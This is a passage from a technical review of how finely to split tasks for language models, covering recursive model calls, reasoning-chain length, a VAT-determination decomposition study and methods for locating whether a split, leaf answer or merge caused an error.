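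The models saw at most five operators in training. On longer expressions, accuracy depended mostly on depth. Among expressions with ten operators, the model got 80% right at depth 4 but 51% at depth 7, close to the 50% expected from guessing. At fixed length, He found an average correlation of −0.92 between depth and accuracy, compared with only −0.21 between length and accuracy at fixed depth.

Those averages make the contrast look slightly clearer than it is. Each correlation with depth is based on only three or four depths, and length had a large effect at first. At depth 5, accuracy dropped from 98% with five operators to 57% with seven, then stayed roughly level as more were added.

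The result seems to contradict the multiplication rule, in which only the number of operations counts. But the model answered in a single pass, without writing down intermediate results, so it was not working through a tree of separate operations. He proposes that each layer of the network resolves about one level of nesting and handles parts of an expression at that level in parallel. But He also found that models with eight layers did almost no better than models with four, which doesn't fit this explanation well, because the extra layers should have resolved deeper nesting. Training on shallow expressions may explain the failure just as well.

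He also built a system in which one model repeatedly finds the innermost parts that are ready to evaluate and another replaces them with their values. At depth 12, it got 66.7% of the true-or-false expressions right, against 51.8% for a model answering in one pass. Accuracy fell more slowly than an exponential curve, which He attributes to correlated errors between steps. Masking probably contributed too, because a mistake on one side of an OR makes no difference if the other side is true.

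### Models that call themselves on parts of a text

*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes the best-known system in which a current model builds its own tree. The long text is stored as a variable in a programming environment instead of being put directly into the model's input. The model writes code to inspect the text, split it and pass pieces to other model calls. These sub-calls just answer when there is only one level of them, but with two or three levels they get their own environments and can split their pieces again.

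One of the tests, OOLONG, closely resembles the count of trial reports. The model gets a list of thousands of questions, must classify each by the type of answer it needs, and then answers a question about the totals, such as which type is more common. OOLONG-Pairs asks for all pairs of users whose questions meet a condition. The other two tests cover large code repositories (CodeQA) and research questions over 1,000 documents (BrowseComp-Plus). The paper's May 2026 revision reports scores for up to three levels.

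| Model and test | Model alone | Environment, no sub-calls | 1 level | 2 levels | 3 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, OOLONG | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 | 56.5 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5, OOLONG-Pairs | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 | 65.5 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5, CodeQA | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 66.0 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5, BrowseComp-Plus | 0.0 | 88.0 | 91.3 | 92.0 | 92.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, OOLONG | 36.0 | 43.5 | 48.0 | 26.0 | 32.0 |
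| Qwen3-Coder, OOLONG-Pairs | 0.1 | 17.3 | 23.1 | 19.0 | 21.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder, CodeQA | 20.0 | 66.0 | 56.0 | 54.0 | 44.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, BrowseComp-Plus | 0.0 | 46.0 | 44.7 | 68.0 | 68.7 |

Sub-calls clearly helped GPT-5 on OOLONG. Giving it the environment without sub-calls lowered its score from 44.0 to 36.0, and adding one level of sub-calls raised it to 56.0. The second and third levels added almost nothing. OOLONG has only 50 questions, so each question is worth two points. On OOLONG-Pairs, GPT-5's score rose with each level, though this test has just 20 questions.

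None of this looks like errors multiplying with depth. One reason may be that the number of levels is only an upper limit, and the model can choose to use fewer. GPT-5's average cost per OOLONG question was $0.43 with a limit of one level and $0.51 with a limit of three. A full three-level tree would presumably have cost far more, so the model probably rarely built one.

Another reason is that many OOLONG questions tolerate errors. In its correct runs, Qwen3-Coder made about 500 sub-calls per question on average. In a tree of that size where every answer had to be right, a 1% error rate would make the root answer almost certainly wrong. But to say which of two types is more common, the model needs only roughly correct counts. Great breadth does little harm when a few wrong leaves, or even many missing ones, rarely change the answer. In one successful run, the code that produced the final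 answer classified no more than 1,000 of the 3,182 questions on the list.

Qwen3-Coder's results are more mixed. Its OOLONG score fell from 48.0 with one level to 26.0 with two, a loss of about eleven questions, which is probably more than chance. Zhang and colleagues attribute its worse results at greater depth to syntax errors. Qwen3-Coder often writes faulty code, and with more levels the sub-calls must also write code, so they fail in the same way. This loss has more to do with the tool than with the questions, since a sub-call that only had to answer in words could not make a syntax error.

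That explanation doesn't cover every test. On BrowseComp-Plus, a second level raised Qwen3-Coder's score from 44.7 to 68.0. Averaged over all four tests, its scores were 43.0, 41.8 and 41.5 with one, two and three levels. The paper is right that greater depth made this model worse on average, but the drop was less than two points and came from averaging a large loss with a large gain.

Some runs failed after the sub-calls had returned their answers. In one OOLONG-Pairs run, Qwen3-Coder built a list of pairs from its sub-calls and stored it, ready to return. It then checked the list repeatedly, rebuilt it five times, and returned a wrong answer that it had written itself instead.

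### Twenty questions and a second level

Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, repeated part of this work with two other models. Wang compared each model alone with the same model using one and two levels of sub-calls, on OOLONG and on a simple search for a phrase hidden in a long text, and concluded that a second level makes models "overthink."

| Model and test | Model alone | 1 level | 2 levels |
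|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3.2, OOLONG | 0.0 | 42.1 | 33.7 |
| Kimi K2, OOLONG | 86.6 | 60.0 | 55.0 |
| DeepSeek v3.2, hidden phrase | 100.0 | 85.0 | 70.0 |
| Kimi K2, hidden phrase | 100.0 | 90.0 | 90.0 |

Each number comes from a single run on 20 questions, so each question accounts for five points. Kimi K2's decline from one level to two on OOLONG amounts to one question, and DeepSeek's to less than two. The largest effect of the second level in the table is DeepSeek's drop of three questions in phrase search. Wang argues that the effects are large enough to stand without a significance test, but Wang's examples, such as the fall from 100% to 70%, compare two levels against no environment, so they don't isolate the effect of the second level.

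DeepSeek's score of zero is misleading too. According to an appendix, the model had found the answers but wrote long explanations instead of the short form that the scoring required. The rise from 0 to 42.1 is therefore weak evidence that splitting improves reasoning, though Wang presents it as the main benefit of one level. These texts were also at most half as long as those Zhang and colleagues used for OOLONG, which may be why Kimi K2 did so well alone.

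Kimi K2 lost 31.6 points on OOLONG, 26.6 of them at the first level. Wang did not test the environment without sub-calls, so this first-level loss could come from splitting the question or from working through code. GPT-5's eight-point drop in the environment without sub-calls suggests that working through code causes at least some of it.

The failed runs that Wang describes are consistent with this. Kimi K2 sometimes returned code that would print the answer instead of the answer itself. DeepSeek spent more than 12 minutes on one question, writing out and rechecking its working, and then did not give the answer in the required form. A third failure is closer to a splitting error. The task was to find the "magic numbers" mentioned in a text, and DeepSeek replied with 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126, the magic numbers of nuclear physics. A call that no longer has the text to work from can only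 use what the model learned in training. Wang doesn't count how often each failure occurred, so we can't tell how much each one lowered accuracy.

Time is a clearer problem than accuracy. DeepSeek took 3.6 seconds to find a hidden phrase on its own, 89 seconds with one level of sub-calls and 345 seconds with two. Some of this delay is avoidable, because Zhang and colleagues' software runs sub-calls one after another instead of at the same time. Token use did not grow at the same rate, and in this test it fell from about 25,000 per question with one level to 20,000 with two. Wang suspects this is because some runs crashed early.

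### Models trained for the role

The models in these two studies followed a prompt that described how to manage sub-calls, but they had not learned to do it. Zhang and colleagues saw signs of this in the Qwen3-Coder runs they collected as training data. In 16% of turns the model misused the marker for a final answer, and in 13% it made a similar mistake when returning a stored result. The researchers corrected such errors and trained the small model Qwen3-8B on about 1,000 of the runs. Its scores rose by a median of 28%, and it worked more than three times as fast. The training tasks were unrelated to the tests, so the model had apparently learned how to manage sub-calls rather than the subject matter.

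A stronger model may still need help breaking a problem into parts. On a set of long reasoning problems made of interdependent parts, GPT-5.2 scored 38.7% alone, 50.6% with one level of sub-calls, and 65.6% when the prompt also gave hints on how to break the problems down. In mathematics, sub-calls without hints lowered its score from 26.0% to 5.6%, and hints raised it to 32.0%. Depth was the same with and without hints, so it cannot explain the loss.

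Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, trained models to call themselves. Each call starts with an empty context, solves its subproblem and returns only the answer. They prove that with enough levels of calls, such a model can solve problems that would otherwise require an exponentially longer context. A fixed number of levels gives no such advantage over a model that periodically summarizes its own work. The theorem assumes that the model makes no mistakes, so it shows why depth might be useful but not how many errors it adds.

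They argue that a mistake in a subproblem can spread upward and that more levels increase this risk, but that mistakes can also spread when a model writes the same amount of reasoning in one long text. An advantage of separate calls is that a call's working disappears when it returns its answer, so mistakes in the working cannot directly affect other calls. But a wrong answer still reaches the call above, without the reasoning that might have revealed the error.

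Their experiments offer some support. They trained three small models of equal size on the same search records to decide which player wins from a given Go position on a 4×4 board. One model wrote its whole search as a single text, one erased parts of its text as it went, and one called itself recursively. The recursive model reproduced the entire search correctly for 91.8% of positions, compared with 73.4% for the single-text model and 71.0% for the erasing model.

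All three named the right winner at least 96% of the time. When Yang and colleagues also required a valid chain of reasoning, the single-text model's score fell from 96.9% to 81.6%, while the recursive model's fell only from 99.2% to 96.9%. When a question has only two possible answers, a model can often get the root right from a faulty tree. Experiments that compare accuracy across depths using only yes-or-no root answers will therefore miss many of the errors lower in the tree.

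*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, suggests why separate calls help. It compared models that saw the whole record of a computation with models that saw only the current subproblem. On problems like those in training, seeing the whole record did no lasting harm. On somewhat longer problems, the accuracy of models that saw the whole record collapsed, while the others stayed accurate. A model that sees the whole record can learn a shortcut. For instance, if an intermediate value happens to match the final answer throughout the training problems, the model can learn to copy it. A model that sees only the current subproblem can't learn this shortcut because it doesn't see that value.

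Even so, training did not remove the effect of size. After training on short searches, the recursive Go model reproduced only 38.5% of longer ones without a mistake, and the other two reproduced 1.0% and 5.6%. The recursive model wrote no code and had trained only on this task, so format and inexperience with the role explain less of the loss here than in Wang's runs. This is an all-must-hold test because a single wrong step spoils a search record, so longer records offer more chances to fail. But these records were also longer than any in the model's training, so its error rate per step may have risen as well.

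## Choosing how finely to split a task

A finer split makes each operation easier but adds operations. The reviewer could ask for the placebo count in all 27 reports at once, which is one hard operation, or use the full tree of 53 easy ones. The better choice depends on how fast each operation's error rate falls as the pieces shrink.

### When another level pays

Let *e*(*d*) be the chance of error per operation in a tree of depth *d*, and *N*(*d*) the number of operations. The root of an all-must-hold tree is right with probability (1 − *e*(*d*))ᴺ⁽ᵈ⁾. Taking logarithms, one more level raises this probability if

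*N*(*d*+1) × ln(1 − *e*(*d*+1)) > *N*(*d*) × ln(1 − *e*(*d*)).

When errors are rare, this simplifies to

*e*(*d*)/*e*(*d*+1) > *N*(*d*+1)/*N*(*d*).

For a finer split to help, the error per operation must fall by a larger factor than the number of operations grows. With a breadth of three, the number of operations goes from 1 to 5, 17 and 53, so the error per operation must fall by a factor of more than 5 at the first level, 3.4 at the second and 3.1 at the third. The first level is the hardest to justify because it adds a split and a merge where there were none.

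Suppose one reading of all 27 reports gives a wrong count 27% of the time. On a steep curve, the error rate per operation grows with the square of the number of reports in a reading, so each level of splitting cuts it ninefold. On a shallow curve, it grows in proportion to the number of reports, so each level cuts it threefold. For simplicity, splits and merges have the same error rate as readings.

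| Depth | Reports per reading | Operations | Steep curve: error each | Root right | Shallow curve: error each | Root right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27 | 1 | 27% | 73% | 27% | 73% |
| 1 | 9 | 5 | 3% | 86% | 9% | 62% |
| 2 | 3 | 17 | 0.33% | 94% | 3% | 60% |
| 3 | 1 | 53 | 0.037% | 98% | 1% | 59% |

On the shallow curve, the total gets less reliable even though the error per operation falls from 27% to 1%. Three readings with a third of the error each carry about the same combined risk as the one they replace, and the splits and merges add more. If software does the splits and merges, the total stays roughly as reliable as before.

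Real curves probably flatten at some point, since a badly written report stays ambiguous even when someone reads it alone. Suppose the error per operation were 27%, 3%, 0.6% and 0.4% at depths zero to three. The root would then be right 73%, 86%, 90% and 81% of the time. The best depth would be two, because adding a third level would cut the error per operation by only a third but triple the number of operations.

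Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, prove a version of this for long texts. They define loss as the negative logarithm of the fraction of the ideal score that a system achieves. If the loss from a single reading grows faster than linearly with the text's length, and the loss per piece stays bounded, then splitting the text beats a single reading beyond some length, even a reading by a stronger model. The second condition can easily fail, because even in their system one manager merges all the partial results, so its input grows with the text too. Their tests used models from 2024, such as GPT-4o, whose accuracy at looking up a stored value dropped quickly beyond tens of thousands of tokens. With newer models, splitting may well start to win only on longer texts.

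### Chain of thought as a series of choices

Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?*, also find a best depth for the reasoning that a language model writes before its answer. They treat the task as picking one of *A* possible answers. The model can pick directly or narrow the answers down in *n* steps with *m* options each, where *m*ⁿ = *A*. The possible chains form a tree, but the model follows only one path through it. A further level therefore adds one operation, whereas it multiplies the operations by the breadth in a decomposition tree, where every node has to be answered.

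In the theory, the error of a single choice grows with the number of options, *m*, for two reasons. Each option has fewer training examples, so a new case tends to lie farther from the nearest example of its kind. The options are also closer together, so the model has to separate cases that are more alike. Each effect multiplies the error by *m*¹ᐟᵏ, where *k*, the intrinsic dimension, is the number of independent directions in which the inputs vary, so the error of one choice grows as *m*²ᐟᵏ. The error of the chain is at most the sum over its steps, *n* × *m*²ᐟᵏ. Answering directly has an error proportional to *A*²ᐟᵏ.

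With 4,096 possible answers and a *k* of 4, the error of each choice grows as the square root of the number of options:

| Steps | Options per step | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,096 | 64 |
| 2 | 64 | 16 |
| 3 | 16 | 12 |
| 4 | 8 | 11.3 |
| 6 | 4 | 12 |
| 12 | 2 | 17 |

In general, error is lowest when each step has exp(*k*/2) options (about 7.4 here), which gives a depth of (2/*k*) ln *A* (about 4.2 here). Adding steps reduces error while each step has more than exp(*k*/2) options and increases it once each step has fewer. Error changes little near the minimum, so using three or six steps instead of four raises it by only about 6%.

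Nadgir and colleagues tested this on two-layer transformers, which are very small models of the same kind as current language models. A true-or-false value at the top of a tree passed down its branches, and each branch either kept it or flipped it. The models learned to work out the value at a given leaf by writing down every value on the path to it. The researchers then lengthened the paths without adding new answers, so that several paths led to the same answer. Longer paths increased error when each step had few options and reduced it when each step had many. The more the paths were lengthened, the more options each step needed before the lengthening helped, as the theory predicts. Error was lowest at an intermediate length.

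The theory is hard to use for setting a step size in a real task. The derivation treats upper bounds on the error as the error itself, and the threshold is extremely sensitive to *k*. In a test on sorting photographs, the error grew with the number of classes at a rate that implies a *k* of 6.45. Nadgir and colleagues call this close to an earlier estimate of 15 ± 5, though it lies outside that range. The threshold would be about 25 options per step if *k* were 6.45 and about 1,800 if it were 15. Nadgir and colleagues acknowledge that both *k* and the number of options are hard to measure in real tasks.

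They also varied the length of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's and DeepSeek-V3's answers to mathematical problems, and error was mostly lowest at intermediate lengths. The hardest group of competition problems had no clear best length. They don't take these results as proof of an optimum. The instructions for longer answers also asked the models to explain their steps and check them, in some cases twice. The longer chains therefore had more checking, but not necessarily smaller steps.

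### Other evidence on the length of reasoning

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When More is Less*, also found that accuracy rises and then falls as a chain gets longer. They explain this with a trade-off close to the one above, in which longer chains have easier steps but accumulate more errors. They found that the best length is shorter for more capable models. *Why Does Reasoning Length Converge?* (2025) reports that the best length is longer for harder problems, in three small models and on problem sets ranging from school arithmetic to competition mathematics. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) attributes the eventual decline to a limit on the model's attention rather than the difficulty of its steps. A builder who accepts that explanation would give each step a fresh, short context before making the steps smaller.

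Several studies control for question difficulty by comparing answers to the same question. In *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025), picking the shortest of several chains raised average accuracy on mathematical tests by 2.2 to 15.7 points compared with picking one at random, and picking the longest lowered accuracy by 5.4 to 18.8 points. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) ranked ten answers per question by length and found the highest accuracy among the four shortest for both models and both test sets.

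These comparisons still don't show that length causes the errors, because a model that has already gone wrong may keep writing. They also measure length in tokens, which is a poor measure of how finely a model has split a problem. In *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* (2025), accuracy rose with the number of steps and fell with the number of tokens, because the models did a lot of rechecking inside single steps. So even if shorter chains do better, finer steps may do better too.

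### Five tax decisions and one to five workers

Santos (2026), in *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination*, varied how a task was divided while holding nearly everything else fixed. The task is to work out the value added tax on an invoice, often a cross-border one. It takes five decisions: what kind of goods or services each line covers, which country's rules apply, what the rate is, whether the line is exempt, and whether the customer must account for the tax instead of the supplier (a "reverse charge"). The last decision depends on the other four.

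All four configurations made the same five decisions with the same tools, automatic checks and model (Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic). They differed only in how many workers shared the decisions. A worker is a model with its own instructions and limited view of the case.

| Workers | Division of the decisions | Right answers | Tokens per case | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All five together | 72% | 11,317 | 12.1 s |
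| 2 | Kind and country / rate, exemption and reverse charge | 83% | 14,590 | 15.8 s |
| 3 | Kind / country / rate, exemption and reverse charge | 83% | 13,591 | 16.7 s |
| 5 | One decision each | 77% | 15,845 | 18.4 s |

The two middle configurations did best, but this was a pilot with 40 invented cases, each run five times. Before looking at the results, Santos decided to count them as support for an intermediate optimum only if a middle configuration beat both ends, with 95% intervals that excluded zero. Two workers beat one by 11 points, with an interval from 1 to 21. They beat five by 6 points, but the interval ran from −0.5 to 12.5, so the result narrowly missed the criterion. None of the four main comparisons was significant after correction for multiple testing. Santos estimates that confirming effects of this size would take about 90 cases.

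The extra tokens might explain some of the gain. A single agent without the coordinating software got 75.5% right, and 76.5% after Santos expanded its instructions so that it used about as many tokens as the two-worker system. It was still 6.5 points behind that system, though the gap could be due to chance.

Santos uses the product of the five step accuracies as a baseline and notes that the measured accuracy could be higher or lower. It would be higher if errors cluster in the same hard cases, and lower if handing results from one worker to the next causes errors of its own. The paper does not report the step accuracies, so it gives no figure for the gap between the measured accuracy and the baseline. It does report where each wrong run first went wrong, but the gap can't be calculated from these counts. Multiplying the five decisions' success rates, each measured among the runs that were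 still correct, gives the overall accuracy whether or not the errors are independent.

The counts are more useful for judging the last split. The three-worker and five-worker systems use identical workers for the first two decisions. In the three-worker system, 193 of 200 runs were still correct after those decisions, and one worker made the remaining three decisions correctly in 166 of those runs (86%). In the five-worker system, 194 runs were still correct, and three separate workers made the remaining decisions correctly in 154 (79%). Nearly all of these failures came at the reverse charge, where the worker had to reconcile records that other workers had written.

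Santos concludes that broad workers fail early and narrow ones fail late. This fits the five-worker system, but the one-worker system failed both early and late. Of its 56 wrong runs, 23 first went wrong on the country and 33 on the reverse charge.

A mistake in the experiment illustrates another drawback of narrow workers. The specification at first didn't give the reverse-charge worker the invoice amounts. It saw them only if an earlier worker happened to repeat them, and the two-worker system failed every case that needed an amount. Santos corrected the specification and reran the whole sweep. Each extra boundary between workers makes an omission like this possible, whereas it can't happen to a worker that has the entire invoice.

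The best division also varied with the type of case. On domestic invoices, a single worker was right 96% of the time, more than any other configuration. On sales between businesses in different countries, a single worker was right 70% of the time, three workers 92%, and five workers 62%. There were ten cases of each type, so these figures are only suggestive.

Santos also planted a wrong record in each case, formatted to pass the automatic checks. Accuracy fell by 31.5 points with one worker and by 46 to 48.5 points with two or more. In a separate test, Santos forced one worker per case to time out. The one-worker system then restarted the whole task and reached 88%, more than any configuration in the main sweep, but used nearly three times its usual tokens. If enough tokens are available, repeating a coarse task might therefore work better than splitting it further, although this result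 was also exploratory.

### Estimating the error at two grain sizes

*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) lists the best subtask size as an open question and suggests it may depend on model size. A builder therefore has to measure it on the task at hand. Suppose the reviewer has 900 reports with known answers. She has the model count the placebo groups in 100 sets of nine reports and then in 300 sets of three, while software splits the stack and adds the counts. If the error rate is lower with sets of three, she then compares sets of three with single reports.

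| Reports per reading | Readings tested | Wrong | Error rate | Predicted accuracy for 27 reports | Readings needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 100 | 9 | 9% | 75% | 3 |
| 3 | 300 | 3 | 1% | 91% | 9 |
| 1 | 900 | 4 | 0.44% | 89% | 27 |

Going from nine reports per reading to three triples the number of readings but cuts the error ninefold, so it is worthwhile. Going from three to one triples the readings again but cuts the error by a factor of only 2.25. It also uses more tokens, because every call repeats the instructions. She should stop at three reports per reading.

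The sample is too small to show that reading three at a time is more accurate than reading one. Three errors in 300 readings are compatible with a true error rate from 0.2% to 2.9%, and four in 900 with a rate from 0.1% to 1.1%. In a case like this, the choice can be based on cost, since the finer split has shown no benefit that would justify three times as many calls.

The predictions in the table also assume independent errors. To avoid that assumption for a single split, she can compare how often the count is right when the model reads the same nine reports together with how often it is right when the model reads them in threes and the software adds up the counts. For the whole tree, Xu and colleagues suggest running the complete system on a few random documents at each candidate size and keeping the size with the best average score. These scores include the errors of splitting and merging,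 but with few documents the best score may be due to luck, so she needs to measure the chosen size's accuracy again on new documents.

Analysis can show where to split some tasks. *An Approach for Systematic Decomposition of Complex LLM Tasks* (2025) rewrites a task, such as scheduling, as a set of constraints and uses a formal measure of their complexity to decide where to split it. On a set of database questions, this method scored 3 to 8 points higher than one that searches over alternative lines of reasoning. Few research questions come in a form that allows this kind of analysis.

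The target is different if the builder plans to ask each question several times and take a vote. According to *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, a step is then small enough when the model is likely to give the right answer and no wrong answer is more likely.

Without such repetition, splitting in a tree where every answer must be right should stop no later than when a node is no easier than its parent. The builder can apply this rule separately to each kind of node, so some branches will be deeper than others. In Santos's five-worker system, the reverse-charge worker was right in 80% of the runs that had been correct up to that point. The worker it replaced had made that decision along with two others, and got all three right 86% of the time.

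## Finding out whether the split, a leaf or the merge went wrong

Santos could identify where each tax calculation first went wrong because all five decisions in every case had known answers. A builder who knows only that the root answer is wrong has to find out whether the fault lies in the split, the leaf answers or the merges. Improving the wrong step won't fix the error, as when a builder uses better readers although the split is bad, or improves the split although the merges add incorrectly.

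### Replacing one part at a time

The most direct method is to replace one part of the tree with a version the builder knows is correct, run the rest, and check whether the root answer is correct. The reviewer can do this on stacks of 27 reports that she has already counted by hand. First she supplies a correct split and lets the model answer the new subquestions and merge the answers. Next she returns to the model's split and supplies the correct answer to each subquestion exactly as worded. Last, she keeps the model's split and leaf answers but does the additions herself.

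Her replacement merge has to use only the subanswers, even if some are wrong. If she rereads the reports while adding, she is answering the root question from scratch, and a fault anywhere in the tree will look like a merge fault.

She also needs to rerun the tree unchanged as a control, because models often give a different answer when asked again. If that alone corrects 10 of 100 wrong roots, and substituting a correct split corrects 30, the split accounts for only about 20. She should test each replacement on trees whose root was right too, since a change that fixes some answers can spoil others.

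### When two faults occur together

Suppose she has 100 wrong totals. In 20, only the split is faulty, in 40 only the leaves, and in 10 only the merges. Another 15 have a faulty split and faulty leaves, 10 have faulty leaves and faulty merges, and 5 have a faulty split and faulty merges. Suppose also that faults never cancel each other out and that the parts she doesn't change behave the same way in every run.

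| Part | Faulty in | Roots restored by replacing it alone | Roots gained in the order split, leaves, merges | Roots gained in the order merges, leaves, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split | 40 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Leaves | 65 | 40 | 55 | 50 |
| Merges | 25 | 10 | 25 | 10 |
| Sum | 130 | 70 | 100 | 100 |

In the last two columns, she keeps each replacement in place while adding the next. The split is blamed for 20% of the wrong totals if she replaces it first and 40% if she replaces it last. This is because, when a tree has two faults, only the second repair corrects the root, so the whole error is attributed to the part she replaces later. If she can improve only one part, the column for single replacements is the useful one. It adds up to 70 because no single repair corrects the root in the 30 trees with two faults.

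In other trees, the credit from single replacements adds up to more than 100%. Suppose the root question is whether more than 12 trials had a placebo group, and the true total is 11. A reader wrongly answers yes for report 14, and the root merge adds one too many, giving 13. Correcting either error lowers the total to 12, which gives the right answer, so the leaves and the merge would each get full credit for the same root. If the question were how many trials had a placebo group, neither correction alone would be enough.

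### Right answers to the wrong subquestions

A faulty split can make the root wrong even when every subanswer is right, for example by leaving out report 18. It can also change the question's meaning, for instance by asking whether each trial had a control group, since a control group could have received an older drug instead of a placebo. Or it may rely on an unjustified leap. Adding up the reports assumes each describes a different trial, so if reports 5 and 21 cover the same trial, the total may be one too high. Ought's judges missed a leap of this kind in the claim about the film's political message.

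Answering the leaves again doesn't help with any of these faults. If the reviewer asks five times whether the trial in report 14 had a control group, she gets five correct answers to the wrong question, and their agreement makes her less likely to suspect the fault. She would do better to look at the split before anyone reads a report and ask whether the root answer would follow if every subanswer were right.

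*Probabilistic Tree-of-thought Reasoning for Answering Knowledge-intensive Complex Questions* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a real system that was asked which Canadian rock band released "Counterparts" and had a drummer in the Modern Drummer Hall of Fame. The model split this into a question about the band and a question about the drummer, and correctly answered Rush and Neil Peart. One version of the system returned the last subanswer, so it gave Neil Peart as the band. Another version gave the merge step the original question along with both subanswers, and it answered Rush.

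On HotpotQA, a set of questions that need facts from several Wikipedia articles, returning the last subanswer lowered the system's score from 64.1 to 51.7. But dropping the merge and letting the model answer the original question from retrieved passages or from memory lowered it by only 0.2 points. So on these questions, most of the benefit came from going back to the original question rather than from combining the subanswers. Combining them mattered more on the other two question sets, where dropping the merge lowered the score by 6.7 points.

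### What counts as a correct split

Replacing a system's split with a reference split can help locate an error, but a mismatch between the two doesn't necessarily mean the system's split is wrong. In *Question Decomposition with Dependency Graphs*, Hasson and Berant (2021) trained three models to turn questions into sequences of steps, then examined 30 outputs per model that did not match the reference. Between 40% and 73% of these were correct, depending on the model. Some expressed the same logic differently, and others used larger or smaller steps. The faults included missing information (10% to 20% of the outputs), extra steps that changed the result (7% to 23%), and a wrong overall structure, such as adding where the question called for subtracting (3% to 17%).

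A score for the split can also be a poor guide to whether the root answer is correct. *OrchestraBench* (2026) compared Claude Sonnet 4.6's work on small nested arithmetic problems against a three-step reference split. The model's final answers were all correct whether it planned the steps or answered in one step, but it recovered all the intermediate results when it planned and only 37% of them when it didn't.

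The reference split is not always the best one for the model that has to answer the subquestions. *Solver-Aware Decompositions for Programming-by-Example* (2026) tests systems that write a program from examples of its input and output. Choosing the reference split whenever it was among a system's candidates raised accuracy by less than two points, and the reference split was sometimes not the best one for the component that wrote the code. So if a tree still fails with the reviewer's correct split, another correct split might have worked.

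### Separate success rates on one task

*Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning* (Hernández-Gutiérrez, Nikitin and colleagues, 2025) measured splits, leaves and merges separately. The model, Llama 3 70B, was given a list of words and had to write, in order, the letter at a given position in each word. It split the list into shorter lists, did the task on each and joined the results. The examples in its prompts came from other kinds of task.

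The table gives their results for 100 lists of each length, with two additions. The number of operations comes from their count of calls to the model. For lists of 50 words, for instance, the system made 17 calls per list, which matches a tree with a breadth of three and a depth of two. The last column is the product of the measured rates, with one factor for each operation.

| Words | Operations | Splits right | Leaves right | Merges right | Root right | Multiplied rates |
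|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 100% | 97% | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| 10 | 4 | 100% | 93% | 99% | 85% | 86% |
| 20 | 10 | 100% | 92% | 96% | 71% | 63% |
| 50 | 17 | 100% | 92% | 93% | 42% | 35% |
| 70 | 26 | 100% | 93% | 85% | 28% | 14% |
| 90 | 26 | 100% | 90% | 81% | 11% | 6% |

The multiplication rule predicts the decline in root accuracy fairly well but overestimates it for the longer lists. Wrong answers may have clustered in the same lists, and some merges may have repaired wrong subanswers. As the lists grew from 20 to 50 words, leaf accuracy stayed at 92% while root accuracy fell from 71% to 42%, mostly because the tree had more operations.

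Improving the least accurate operation doesn't always help the most. At 90 words, merges were right less often than leaves, but the tree had about 16 leaves and only 5 merges. By the multiplication rule, perfect merges would raise root accuracy from 6% to 19%, while perfect leaves would raise it to 35%.

Splits look flawless here because cutting up a list is easy. Even so, when the prompts used examples from the same task, 6% of splits went wrong at 90 words. Splitting an open-ended research question is a different skill, so these rates are almost no help in predicting how often it would go wrong.

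Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues also prove that, in trees where every operation must be right, splitting a question can beat answering it directly only if the top split and merge are together more reliable than the direct answer. Otherwise, even perfect leaves wouldn't make the split worthwhile, so a builder should compare the two before spending money on the leaves.

This limit doesn't apply to merges that can recover from wrong inputs. Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues told the model that it could fix mistakes while merging, and they show one case in which it did. The task was to replace each word in a list with its length and reverse the order. One subquestion was missing its data and got a wrong subanswer, but the root merge still produced the right result. They don't report how often this happened. In the recoveries they observed, the model ignored the subanswers and solved the original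 problem directly, which works only when the root question is easy enough to answer without a tree.

### Sorting failures by hand

Without reference parts to substitute, researchers usually read through failed runs and assign each a cause. Cao and colleagues did this for 150 wrong answers from their system, ProbTree, which ran on a version of GPT-3. At each node, ProbTree chooses among an answer based on the subanswers, one based on retrieved passages and one from the model's memory, according to its confidence in each.

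| Cause | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultihopQA | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer was right but scored as wrong | 19 | 23 | 23 | 65 |
| Fault in the dataset | 8 | 8 | 4 | 20 |
| No relevant passage found | 4 | 6 | 7 | 17 |
| Wrong conclusion from good material | 3 | 4 | 7 | 14 |
| Faulty split | 8 | 6 | 4 | 18 |
| Right answer available but not chosen | 8 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

The tree was not at fault in 85 of the 150 cases. Faulty splits account for 18 of the other 65, or 28%, and the remaining causes were almost as common. The category of wrong conclusions combines leaves that misread a relevant passage with merges that went wrong on correct subanswers, so the table doesn't show how often each happened. It also lists only one cause per answer, so it doesn't show which answers had more than one fault.

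These shares don't apply to other systems. *PRoH* (2025), which describes a system that answers questions from a network of stored facts, attributes 43% of errors to the final answer step and 33% to planning.

Sometimes the fault lies outside the split, the leaves and the merges. In *Decomposed Prompting* (2022), Khot, Trivedi and colleagues had GPT-3 solve arithmetic word problems in writing. The usual software then looked for a number after the words "answer is", and failed when GPT-3 phrased its conclusion differently. Replacing only this step with a second call to GPT-3, which found the answer in the text, raised accuracy from 78% to 95% on one set of problems and from 36% to 50.6% on another. Someone who checked only the final answers would have mistaken these extraction failures for bad reasoning.

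### Human-made and model-made splits

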